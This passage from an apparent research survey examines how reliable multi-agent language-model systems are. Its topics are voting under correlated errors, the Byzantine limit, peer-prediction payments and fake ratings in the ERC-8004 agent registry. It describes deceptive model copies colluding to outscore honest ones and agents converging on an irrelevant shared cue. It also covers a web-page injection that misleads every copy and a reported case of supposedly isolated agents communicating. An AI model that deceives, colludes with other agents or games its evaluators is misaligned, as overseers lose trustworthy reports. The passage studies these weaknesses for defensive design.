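Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim that voting can bring language-model agents to this standard. Their system divides a job into small actions, gives each action to five agents and takes the most common answer. If the agents disagree too much, it adds more, up to thirteen. Patel and colleagues also claim that eleven agents, each wrong 5 per cent of the time, would meet the standard even with an error correlation of about 0.99.

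This contradicts the effective-number formula, by which eleven such agents are worth 1.01. The mistake lies in the last step of the derivation. Patel and colleagues suppose that with probability ρ all the agents act as one and fail together with probability p, and that otherwise they fail independently. If P is the chance that an independent majority fails, the vote fails with probability

(1 − ρ)P + ρp.

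To find the largest tolerable correlation, set this equal to the target T and solve for ρ:

ρ = (T − P) / (p − P).

*The Six Sigma Agent* instead gives (p − T)/(p − P), which is one minus the correct value, so a correlation that should be almost zero comes out as almost one.

The table applies Patel and colleagues' formula to eleven agents. Even with no correlation between them, P is 5.8 in a million, which exceeds the target of 3.4 in a million. Thirteen agents would fail about once in a million if they were independent, and would still meet the target with a correlation of up to 0.00005.

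| Error correlation | Failures per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 |
| 0.01 | 506 |
| 0.08, reported for models from different families | 4,005 |
| 0.42, reported for copies of one model | 21,003 |
| 0.99 | 49,500 |
| A single agent | 50,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 gives about 5 failures in 10,000, roughly 150 times the target. Adding agents barely helps, because it can reduce P but not the other term, ρp.

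Even these figures may be too low, because the formula is not a true upper bound. For three agents that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a failure rate of 15 per cent, but the rate in the earlier example reached 28 per cent. Voting can still produce the right answer when all the agents find a question hard, if their wrong answers differ. Patel and colleagues assume that they do, but Kim and colleagues' results make that doubtful, at least for multiple-choice questions.

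Patel and colleagues report 3.4 defects per million across three business uses, but they derive their defect figures in an appendix from the formula for independent errors, so the figures are not evidence that real agents fail that rarely. For thirteen agents, the formula gives 1.0, not 3.4. Their system adds agents only when the first five disagree, so a mistake that all five share gets no further review. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias common to all agents.

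### Mixing, auditing and checking

A lead agent can look for agents that make different mistakes. The easiest way is to use models from different developers, which helps somewhat. In the Fermi study, a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 per cent less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. But none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team made up only of the most accurate model. Raising the randomness of a model's answers made them more varied but changed the team's error by about 1 per cent at most.

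Adding weaker agents can also make a vote less accurate than the best agent alone. If one agent is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 70 per cent, the majority is right only 87 per cent of the time, even if their errors are independent. Weighting these votes by accuracy would leave the decision to the best agent. Something similar happened with Kota's election questions, where the best single model was right on 95 per cent and the vote on 91 per cent. Choosing an agent from a different developer is therefore worthwhile if it is nearly as accurate as the others, or if the lead agent weights the votes.

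Another approach is to judge the reasoning behind the votes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, split each agent's reasoning into steps and merge steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches where the agents' reasoning differs. At each fork, an auditor, which is also a language model, compares the next few steps and chooses the better-supported branch. Yang and colleagues train the auditor on cases where the more popular branch is not reliably right. In the revenue example, such an auditor could find that A added up four calendar quarters while B read the annual total, and then decide which figure answers the question.

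On average, the method was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. When a correct minority had been outvoted, the method recovered the right answer 65 per cent of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 82 per cent of the time on a set of harder competition problems. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Steps of arithmetic are also easier to check than interpretations of ambiguous evidence, and the auditor may share the agents' bias.

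An audit of this kind works only if at least one agent reasoned correctly. On 114 of the 203 questions that Kota's majority got wrong, no model had the right answer, so even a perfect choice among the models' answers would have been right on only 90 per cent of all the questions.

Finding the remaining errors requires evidence from outside the group, such as the company's audited accounts in the revenue example. Checking takes time, so the lead agent has to choose which answers to check, and disagreement can help it choose. Kota's models were right on 88 per cent of questions when they agreed and on 58 per cent when they disagreed. Knight and Leveson describe a similar use of disagreement in the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and any large difference between them disconnected the system so that backup procedures could take over.

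However, checking only the split votes would have missed the 114 unanimous errors, which were more than half of the majority's errors. Of these, 102 fell in the half of the questions where the models' average stated confidence was lower. A system that accepted only unanimous, confident answers would have been right on 97.9 per cent of them, but would have sent 53 per cent of the questions to a person. Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions, so it may work less well on new ones. Occasionally checking confident, unanimous answers would show whether the threshold still works, and would avoid treating agreement as proof, a mistake that also affects payment schemes that reward agreement.

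A check has to address the mistake the agents share. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in a Fermi problem and had a program multiply them. This made the estimates worse, because the models chose the wrong factors and exact multiplication could not correct them.

### The Byzantine limit

Designers of distributed computer systems set a stricter requirement for groups in which some members may lie. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described it as the problem of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. A faulty member may stay silent, give a wrong answer, or tell different members different things. For n members to reach agreement with up to f faulty ones, the usual requirement is

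n ≥ 3f + 1.

When messages can arrive late, an honest member of a group of n can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the f faulty members may never answer. But the missing replies may come from slow honest members, in which case f of the replies received are false and n − 2f are honest. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. A group of ten agents can therefore tolerate three faulty ones.

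The rule guarantees that the honest members will reach the same decision as long as no more than f members are faulty. The designer has to estimate f, and a small f is hard to justify when the agents are identical. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty. If their faults are independent, more than three will be faulty in about one task in a thousand. If all ten run on the same model and fail together, that rises to one task in twenty. A malicious instruction on a web page could cause such a shared failure by misleading every copy that reads it.

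Patel and colleagues require only 2f + 1 agents because they treat a model's errors as *crash faults*, in which a program stops. But a mistaken model keeps running, and its wrong answer counts as a vote. 2f + 1 agents can still be enough if a reliable program counts the votes and every agent answers, since f + 1 right answers outnumber f wrong ones. This depends just as heavily on a limit on how many agents fail together.

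Keeping agents apart is one way to stop faults from spreading, but the separation can fail unnoticed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluation organisation METR, describes one such failure, in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact.

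## Paying agents for agreement beyond chance

Checking answers against outside evidence takes a lot of work, so a client might prefer to encourage agents to be careful by rewarding good reports. The reward can be money, a better reputation, or a training signal that makes a language model more likely to answer the same way again. But a client that can't tell which reports are right can't reward only the right ones. *Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, avoids this problem by rewarding each agent according to how its report compares with other agents' reports.

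### Why plain agreement fails

Suppose the lead agent asks B and C whether revenue rose last year at each company on a long list, and gives each a point whenever they agree. If they read the accounts, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so each earns an average of 0.68 points per question. If both always answer "yes", each earns a full point per question without reading the accounts.

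Paying for plain agreement also discourages honest agents from reporting anything unusual. Suppose revenue rose at 90 per cent of the companies and C reports honestly. If B finds that a company's revenue fell, B has probably misread the accounts, and there is a 62 per cent chance that C will answer "yes". B therefore earns more on average by also answering "yes", despite its own finding.

### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

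Miller and his co-authors' method required the client to know in advance how the agents' observations were correlated. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), later methods avoid this either by asking the agents themselves or by using several similar tasks. An early method of the second kind comes from Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, who designed it for online workers and for students who grade each other's work. An agent's score is

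agreement on a shared question − agreement on unrelated questions.

The first term is 1 if the two agents give the same answer and 0 otherwise. To compute the second, the client uses a different set of other questions for each agent, with no question in both sets. If one agent answered "yes" to a fraction x of its set and the other to a fraction y of its set, the second term is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), which is how often they would agree if they answered independently at random with those frequencies.

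If half the true answers are "yes", honest agents answer "yes" half the time, so the second term averages 0.50. B and C each score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per question for honest work. Always answering "yes" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does guessing.

The subtraction also gives agents a reason to report unusual findings. When revenue rose at 90 per cent of the companies, C answers "yes" to 74 per cent of questions overall, but to only 62 per cent of those where B finds a fall. Each of B's answers counts once towards agreement on its own question and, on average, once towards the subtraction for another question. If B finds a fall but answers "yes", it therefore loses 0.12 points on average (0.62 minus 0.74), while the honest "no" gains 0.12 (0.38 minus 0.26).

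Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if every agent that makes an effort is right more than half the time, honest work is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. If the agents also can't tell the questions apart before they start work, no other equilibrium pays more. One unlikely equilibrium, in which everybody works and then reports the opposite of what they found, pays the same. Everybody guessing is also an equilibrium, with a score of zero.

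For two agents with accuracies p and q, when a share h of the true answers is "yes", the average score for honest work is

2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)h(1 − h).

The score is therefore small when one answer is rare. If h is 0.9 instead of 0.5, B and C earn 0.065 per question instead of 0.18. If reading the accounts costs an agent one cent per question, the client must pay more than 15 cents a point to make the work worthwhile, compared with about 6 cents when the answers are evenly split.

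Adding a few trusted agents that always work honestly removes the equilibrium in which everybody guesses, even if the client doesn't know which agents they are. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that this holds however small the trusted share is. But the payments must still cover the cost of the work. If only one comparison in a hundred is with a trusted agent, an agent that works while the others guess earns a hundredth of the normal score, so the client would have to pay about a hundred times as much per point.

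The method covers only yes-or-no questions. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extend it to questions with more answers. Rewarding only identical answers can fail for such questions, because an agent that would give an essay a 3 may expect others to be more likely than usual to give it a 4. Their *Correlated Agreement* mechanism gives a point for any pair of answers that occur together more often than chance would predict, and subtracts the points that the same rule gives when the two answers come from different tasks. They prove that no strategy pays more than honest reporting and that any strategy that ignores the task pays strictly less. The guarantee needs only two agents and three tasks, but the client has to know which answers occur together more often than chance would predict, or estimate this from many reports. The proof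 also assumes that the tasks are alike and independent, and that agents care about their reports only because of the payment, which would not be true of an agent whose operator wants a rival company to look bad.

### Following the same irrelevant cue

The subtraction removes agreement that doesn't vary from question to question, but not agreement that varies for reasons unrelated to the right answer. Suppose B and C both answer "yes" whenever the company's name has an even number of letters, which is true of half the names and has nothing to do with revenue. They always agree on a shared question and agree half the time on unrelated ones, so they score 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, the same as two agents that read every set of accounts without a mistake.

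| What the two agents do | Agreement, same question | Agreement, different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always answer "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One works honestly, the other guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both work honestly, errors independent | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both work honestly, error correlation 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Both follow the letters in the name | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

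B and C might have colluded by agreeing on the cue. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule this out by assuming that agents don't know whose answers the client will compare with theirs. But a convention known to every agent works with any partner, and two copies of one language model may react to the same irrelevant detail without any contact. The formula uses only the answers, so the same answers earn the same payment whether they come from collusion, shared bias or skill.

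Even a weaker bias, such as the error correlation of 0.5 in the table, distorts the payments. Two honest agents with that correlation earn nearly twice as much as two equally accurate agents with independent errors. Kota measured slightly higher correlations between models from different companies. Replacing C with an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time and errs independently of B would give B a score of 0.24, still less than the 0.34 it gets with a partner that shares its mistakes. A lead agent that chose its helpers by these scores would gradually collect similar agents.

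*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no better formula can solve this problem in general if it uses only the agents' reports and doesn't rely on knowing how their observations are related. Suppose a freely available cue follows the same statistical pattern as the agents' careful observations. Any such method must pay the same for both because it can't distinguish them, and following the cue takes less effort. Every agent is then better off if they all follow the cue. The theorem shows that such situations exist, not that agents will always find a cue. But hiding the cues is difficult, because a simple calculation can turn any text that all the agents see into an arbitrary "yes" or "no".

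Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their proof, like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, assumes that an agent learns only one thing about each task.

### An experiment with sweets

Agents might still report honestly in practice if honesty is the most obvious strategy. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with about 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds of a Halloween game. In each round, every player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from the same house, then told a clown which they had received. One type of house gave out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had. The clown paid each player according to how the players' claims compared.

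In the first version, players averaged 91 cents a round if everybody was honest and $1.50 if everybody claimed M&M's. By the end, all the players in about 46 per cent of games were claiming M&M's whatever they received, and at most 5 per cent of games had settled on honesty. In another version, players earned 15 cents for identical claims and an average of 50 cents for honesty. They mostly avoided making identical claims, but none of the 103 games settled on honesty. When Gao and colleagues instead paid a flat 90 cents a round, two thirds of the players were honest throughout.

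The experiment shows that an honest equilibrium may not attract people even when it pays better than the obvious alternative. The experiment is weaker evidence against Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, because it tested an earlier one that pays for each task separately. The players on flat pay also played alone and couldn't see anyone else's claims. Honest reporting took no work, since players only had to name the sweet they held. When finding the answer does take work, flat pay gives an agent no reason to do that work.

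Other evidence is mixed. Shnayder and colleagues mention a study in which coordination on uninformative answers did not seem to be a problem, perhaps because there were too many possible answers for people to settle on one. The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* finds a 2020 attempt to test peer prediction on long-term forecasts unconvincing.

### Checking a random sample

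A client that can check some answers has a simpler option. It compares a random sample with a trusted evaluation, pays for those according to how well they match, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. The smallest share of answers it must check is

cost of the work / extra payment that the work earns on a checked answer.

Suppose reading the accounts costs an agent one cent per question, and a checked answer earns 20 cents if it is right. An agent that reads is right 80 per cent of the time, and one that follows the letters in the name is right 50 per cent of the time, so reading adds 6 cents to the expected payment for a checked answer. If the client checks more than one answer in six, reading earns an agent more than it costs, whatever the other agents do.

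Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that using peer prediction on the unchecked answers never reduces the number of checks the client needs to make honesty the best outcome for all the agents, and often increases it. Their proof covers every method they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the agents' observations, and it assumes that a free cue spreads evenly over the possible answers. In the example, if the client pays 20 cents a point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula for unchecked answers, honest agents earn 3.6 cents for each of these answers and agents that follow the cue earn 10. The client would have to check 60 per cent of the answers before honest work paid as well as everybody following the cue. Peer prediction works against the checks here because it rewards each agent for agreeing with the group.

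Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. Their disagreement with Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown is partly about the size of the bonus. If a correct checked answer earned $2, checking one answer in sixty would be enough, but agents' earnings would depend heavily on luck. Gao et al. don't count the cost of the payments because they have grades and points in mind rather than money. They had already used random checks for peer grading in a large class over three years, and reported that the system worked well.

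Spot checks also penalise a bias that all the agents share, provided the checker doesn't share it. But they only work if someone can establish the right answer to at least some of the questions.

### Scoring language models with a weaker model

Developers train language models partly on people's rankings of alternative answers, and there is often no ground truth to check these rankings against. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying people for their rankings according to Kendall's tau, which measures how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order. Honest ranking remains worthwhile even for people who dislike risk. But if everybody ranked the answers by length, they would agree perfectly without judging the answers' quality.

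Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to the models themselves. Several models answer a question, and another model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one of them was to give its answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert read scores

log P(peer's answer, given this answer) − log P(peer's answer).

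With natural logarithms, an answer that doubles the expert's probability scores about 0.69, and one that leaves that probability unchanged scores 0. The subtraction again removes credit for what the expert would have predicted anyway.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs and no reference answers. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

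Weak experts were often better than strong ones at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert relies more on the answers it reads because it can predict less on its own. A misleading answer therefore harms its predictions more and receives a lower score. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over a hundredfold.

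The scores are a less reliable guide to whether an individual answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion, so with the larger expert, wrong answers tended to score higher. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. The correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Looking up a company's revenue is probably closer to general knowledge than to mathematics.

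The shared-cue problem also appeared here, in a test with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert. Deceptive copies scored below honest ones when only one was deceptive, but above them when two or three were. All the deceptive copies had instructions to deceive, so one copy's false answer could help the expert predict another's. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems cover only a model that deceives alone, and leave collusion to later research.

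The choice of expert therefore matters a great deal, and they recommend testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. A client with such a set could also use it to spot-check the agents directly.

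## ERC-8004: a public registry of ratings for AI agents

A client that cannot check an agent's answers can still consult ratings from the agent's earlier clients. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for publishing such ratings where anyone can read them. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) first described the standard in August 2025, and it has been live on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, since January 2026. According to Singh (2026), its proposers come from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. They want agents from different organisations to find and hire one another without depending on a company to keep the scores.

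A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single party can alter or delete an entry. A *smart contract* is a program on the blockchain that anyone can use. People and agents act through *wallets*, accounts that each have an address and a secret key, and they pay a small fee for every entry they add. Anyone can open a wallet without giving a name or getting permission, so one person can have thousands.

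### Three registries

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file. The file describes the agent and can list its *service endpoints*, the addresses where other programs can reach it. The owner can sell the number or give it away. Ratings refer to the number, so the agent's record passes to the new owner.

The Reputation Registry stores clients' ratings. Each feedback record contains the agent's number, the client's wallet address, a numerical value and up to two tags for what the value measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a file, which may include details of the task and proof of payment. The contract takes the client's address from the transaction, according to Quicknode (2026), a company that runs a website for browsing the registries. This prevents people from posting ratings from someone else's wallet. Clients can withdraw a rating, but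 it stays visible.

The Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the result. The validator then gives the work a mark from 0 to 100. Under a later draft from Ethereum, the agent's owner chooses the validator, so a client would still have to decide whether to trust that validator.

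Two records show how little a rating may contain. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) dates from the day after the launch and gives an agent 80, with no tags, task or payment. Its comment is "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." In June, another client gave 82 for "accuracy" to an agent that decodes smart contracts. The attached file, which Quicknode also displays, describes a check of the agent's registration and responsiveness, not of anything it had decoded.

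The contract's only rule about who may rate an agent is that it rejects ratings from the agent's owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to manage the agent. Early drafts also required the agent to sign a permission for each client before that client could rate it. This would have kept out strangers who wanted to harm an agent's score, but the agent could have refused permission to clients it expected to complain. The later of these drafts stated that owners could still inflate their agents' scores through fake clients. The deployed version dropped both the permission requirement and that draft's fixed rating scale of 0 to 100.

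ERC-8004 leaves scoring to others. Its contract can return an average, but only a plain average over the reviewers and tags the caller selects.

### Mostly empty registrations

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the registry's launch on each to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
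|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a valid file that told clients where to reach them. The count relies on the endpoints that owners declared, so some of these agents may not be reachable.

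Owners often registered agents in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of all the agents, and 53 per cent of agents had no registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most of the agents with a usable description share the same one, which describes a trading agent. An owner may have an honest reason to create an empty entry, such as reserving a number for later use. A platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. At the end of the study, 11,800 of the rated agents on Base, about two in five, had no link to a registration file, and it is harder to explain why anyone would rate an empty entry.

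### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before an agent can use it to decide whom to trust, and found that the average meets none of them. The values must be comparable, a few hostile ratings must not be able to move the average arbitrarily far, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and forging a score must cost more than the forger can gain.

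The values are not comparable because clients use the same field for different things. Some rate quality out of 100, some rate it out of 5, some write 1 for "yes", and some enter revenue in dollars. If B had one rating of 90 out of 100, one of 4 out of 5 and a record of 1,600 dollars in revenue, its average would be about 565. Selecting only the values with a particular tag does not always help. The nineteen ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum range from 3 to 100 with a median of 4, apparently because some clients rated out of 5 and others out of 100.

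An agent's score on one blockchain also barely predicted its score on another. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. This is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, leaving little variation to compare.

A single rating can move the average to any level because the contract accepts values as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker who wants an average of t posts the value

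x = (n + 1)t − nm.

Suppose agent A has twenty ratings that average 90. A single new rating of −750 would lower its average to 50, because 21 × 50 − 20 × 90 = −750. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would protect that agent, since one rating of 0 would lower its average by only 0.1. But most agents have far fewer ratings. Agents on Base have about four each on average, and adding a 0 to four ratings of 90 lowers the average rating to 72. An attacker can also post many ratings, because the contract doesn't limit how often one wallet may rate the same agent. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

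There is little evidence that reviewers had used the agents they rated. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Reviewers might have dealt with the agents without recording it, so Xiong and colleagues also searched for payments on Base through x402, a protocol that agents use to pay for online services. They found that 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never sent such a payment to anyone, and these reviewers wrote 94.9 per cent of the ratings.

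Xiong and colleagues call these figures conservative because they counted reviewers' payments to any recipient. The figures are conservative for x402 payments but not for interactions in general, since a client may have used a free service, paid in another way, or paid from a different wallet. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one developer describes companies whose payments a regulated custodian signs with its own key. The figures therefore show that almost nobody can verify the ratings, but they don't show that almost all the ratings are invented.

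Forging a rating costs only the transaction fee. The median fee was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues used an average rating of 90 as the threshold for trusting an agent, and found that one rating of 100 was enough to raise the median agent to it. For example, an agent with a single rating of 80 would reach 90 with one rating of 100. An agent with twenty ratings that average 85 would need ten ratings of 100, which would cost about 3 cents on Base.

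Xiong and colleagues compared this cost with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one payment that could be attributed to them, the median total was 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of one rating. The ratio is only a rough guide, because an attacker's gain depends on future business rather than past receipts. The small total suggests that clients didn't yet have much money at risk on these scores. The study doesn't establish that any client lost money by relying on a false rating.

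### Tracing reviewers to their funders

A new wallet needs money for fees before it can post a rating, and the blockchain records who sent that money. Xiong and colleagues used these records to look for wallets controlled by the same party. They found the first wallet to fund each reviewer, then the first wallet to fund that one, and so on back to a starting point. If several reviewers shared a starting point, on one blockchain or across several, the researchers flagged them as a possible coordinated campaign. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated the scores.

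| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score for affected agents with ratings left | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different shares for agents left with no ratings, at 15.5, 72.3 and 89.4 per cent.

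Shared funding suggests common control, but it can have innocent explanations. A cryptocurrency exchange becomes the first funder of any new wallet its customers withdraw money to, and a platform might give each new user a small balance for fees. Xiong and colleagues removed some of these cases by excluding smart contracts as first funders, but exchanges and platforms can also send money from ordinary wallets. Nobody has checked the flagged reviewers against a list of known fakes, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

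The ratings with proof of payment add to this doubt. On Base, the method flagged the reviewers who left 92.6 per cent of them, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof means little, because the contract never verifies it. But most of these proofs refer to real payments, made through an escrow service that holds a client's money until the work is done. The reviewers may have paid their own accomplices or cited other people's payments. They may also have been genuine customers whose wallets shared a funder. Xiong and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right, because the escrow records don't link a payment to a particular registered agent.

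The reviewers' behaviour is better evidence of coordination than the funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder links 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. They rated only 312 agents, and 73 per cent of their ratings had the value 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. The main test doesn't count this link because the wallets' first funder was a smart contract, so the method can miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag innocent ones. A careful attacker could also avoid the test by funding each wallet from a different source.

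On Ethereum, flagged ratings raised scores, and they reached 81 per cent of the rated agents that had a valid file and a service endpoint. This is what one would expect if owners were buying praise for agents that clients might hire. But coordinated ratings aren't always promotional. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings lowered the scores of agents that also had other ratings. Many reviewers on Base used tags such as "contractrisk", so some groups may be automated services that assess thousands of agents from several wallets. Such a service's ratings could be sincere, but its wallets should count as one reviewer.

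The results therefore support a narrower claim than the abstract's statement that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior". On BNB Smart Chain and Base, a client has little basis for treating most of the ratings as independent, but it is unknown how many are fraudulent.

### A filter for the client to supply

Ethereum's draft warns that fake accounts can manipulate an average over all reviewers, and it does not offer that raw average as a measure of trust. The deployed contract requires the caller to name the reviewers it wants to include. The draft describes the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, with other developers expected to build services that judge the reviewers and calculate better scores. On this view, the attack with a rating of −750 works only against a client that ignores the instructions.

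Xiong and colleagues accept this account of the design, but reply that the services meant to judge reviewers don't yet exist. Choosing a single tag doesn't make the values comparable, and any outside scorer has to start from the same unverified ratings. Some scoring services do exist, such as Quicknode's website, which counts only values from 0 to 100 with approved tags, and Helixa, which calculates its own score for agents on Base. Quicknode's filter deals with incompatible scales, but would still accept a fake rating of 100 with the right tag.

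A lead agent could count only reviewers it already trusts. New fake wallets would then have no effect, but the lead agent would find ratings for very few agents. The average reviewer on Base rated about nine agents, so twenty trusted reviewers would cover at most about 190 of the 28,592 rated agents.

EigenTrust extends a short list of trusted parties by following their ratings of others, but this requires agents that rate one another. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that such ratings are rare and that the network they form is sparse. The defence correctly describes what the standard promises, but for now clients who want to filter ratings by trusted rater have almost no trusted raters to filter by.

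### Proposed changes and later developments

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes. They propose a standard test of whether an agent in the Identity Registry is active, so that search tools can hide empty entries. They also propose a list of approved tags, each with a unit and a range that the contract would enforce, with one tag serving as the overall rating. Both changes would be useful even if every reviewer were honest.

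They would also replace the plain average with a median or an average that leaves out extreme values, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. This would stop the attack that uses a single rating, but not one that uses many wallets. If A has twenty honest ratings, an attacker with 21 wallets controls the median. On Base, the 21 ratings would cost about 6 cents, plus the fees for funding the wallets.

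Another change would require each rating to refer to a verified payment or task, or at least show whether it does. Requiring this would exclude people who had never dealt with the agent. But an owner could still pay its own agent from a second wallet and get the money back minus fees. Weighting ratings by the amount paid has the same weakness, since the owner can reuse the same 100 dollars. If an escrow service kept 5 per cent, each 100-dollar payment would cost the owner 5 dollars, far more than a rating costs now.

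Xiong and colleagues also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they would lose if somebody successfully disputed the rating. As with deposits for the work itself, this deters only detectable lies. A developer on the discussion thread proposes that agents deposit money instead, and that clients receive it when the work fails. Another participant argues that the proposers were right to leave enforcement to separate layers rather than include it in the base standard. That keeps the standard simple, but clients may use the ratings without the layers meant to make them safe.

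The last proposed change is a default defence against fake accounts. It would group reviewers by shared funding or verified identity, limit each group's influence, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to wallets that share the owner's funding. If a group turns out to be genuine customers, limiting its influence does less harm than deleting its reviews. But the rule would still depend on the funding test, and attackers would have a new reason to evade it. Xiong and colleagues haven't built or tested any of the changes.

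They report that they sent their main findings to the proposers and revised the paper in response to the feedback, which they don't quote. No later revision of the standard appears to have adopted the six changes. Use has grown since then. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities on blockchains at more than 550,000 by October 2026. It still calls ERC-8004 a proposed standard, and its own scheme limits how much clients can lose to fake accounts instead of trying to identify those accounts.

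The Validation Registry could provide the independent checks that the ratings lack, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the registry as running only on test networks while a working group finished one of its proof methods. In June, the standard's official code repository added another blockchain, 0G, and 0G Labs' announcement (2026) lists only the identity and reputation contracts.

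Some developers have built validators for test networks. On the discussion thread, the makers of AgentChain describe one that settles disputes about a computation by repeatedly narrowing down where the two sides disagree. It needs eleven rounds to find the disputed step in a program with 4 billion steps, and a contract can then check that step. This method can show that an agent ran a program incorrectly, but not that B took its revenue figure from the right table.

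## Limiting the influence of fake identities

Tests that try to identify fake reviewers, such as the funding test for ERC-8004 ratings, can miss a careful attacker and wrongly flag honest customers. Some methods instead limit the combined influence of an attacker's accounts, however many there are, without having to identify them.

### Copying the whole network

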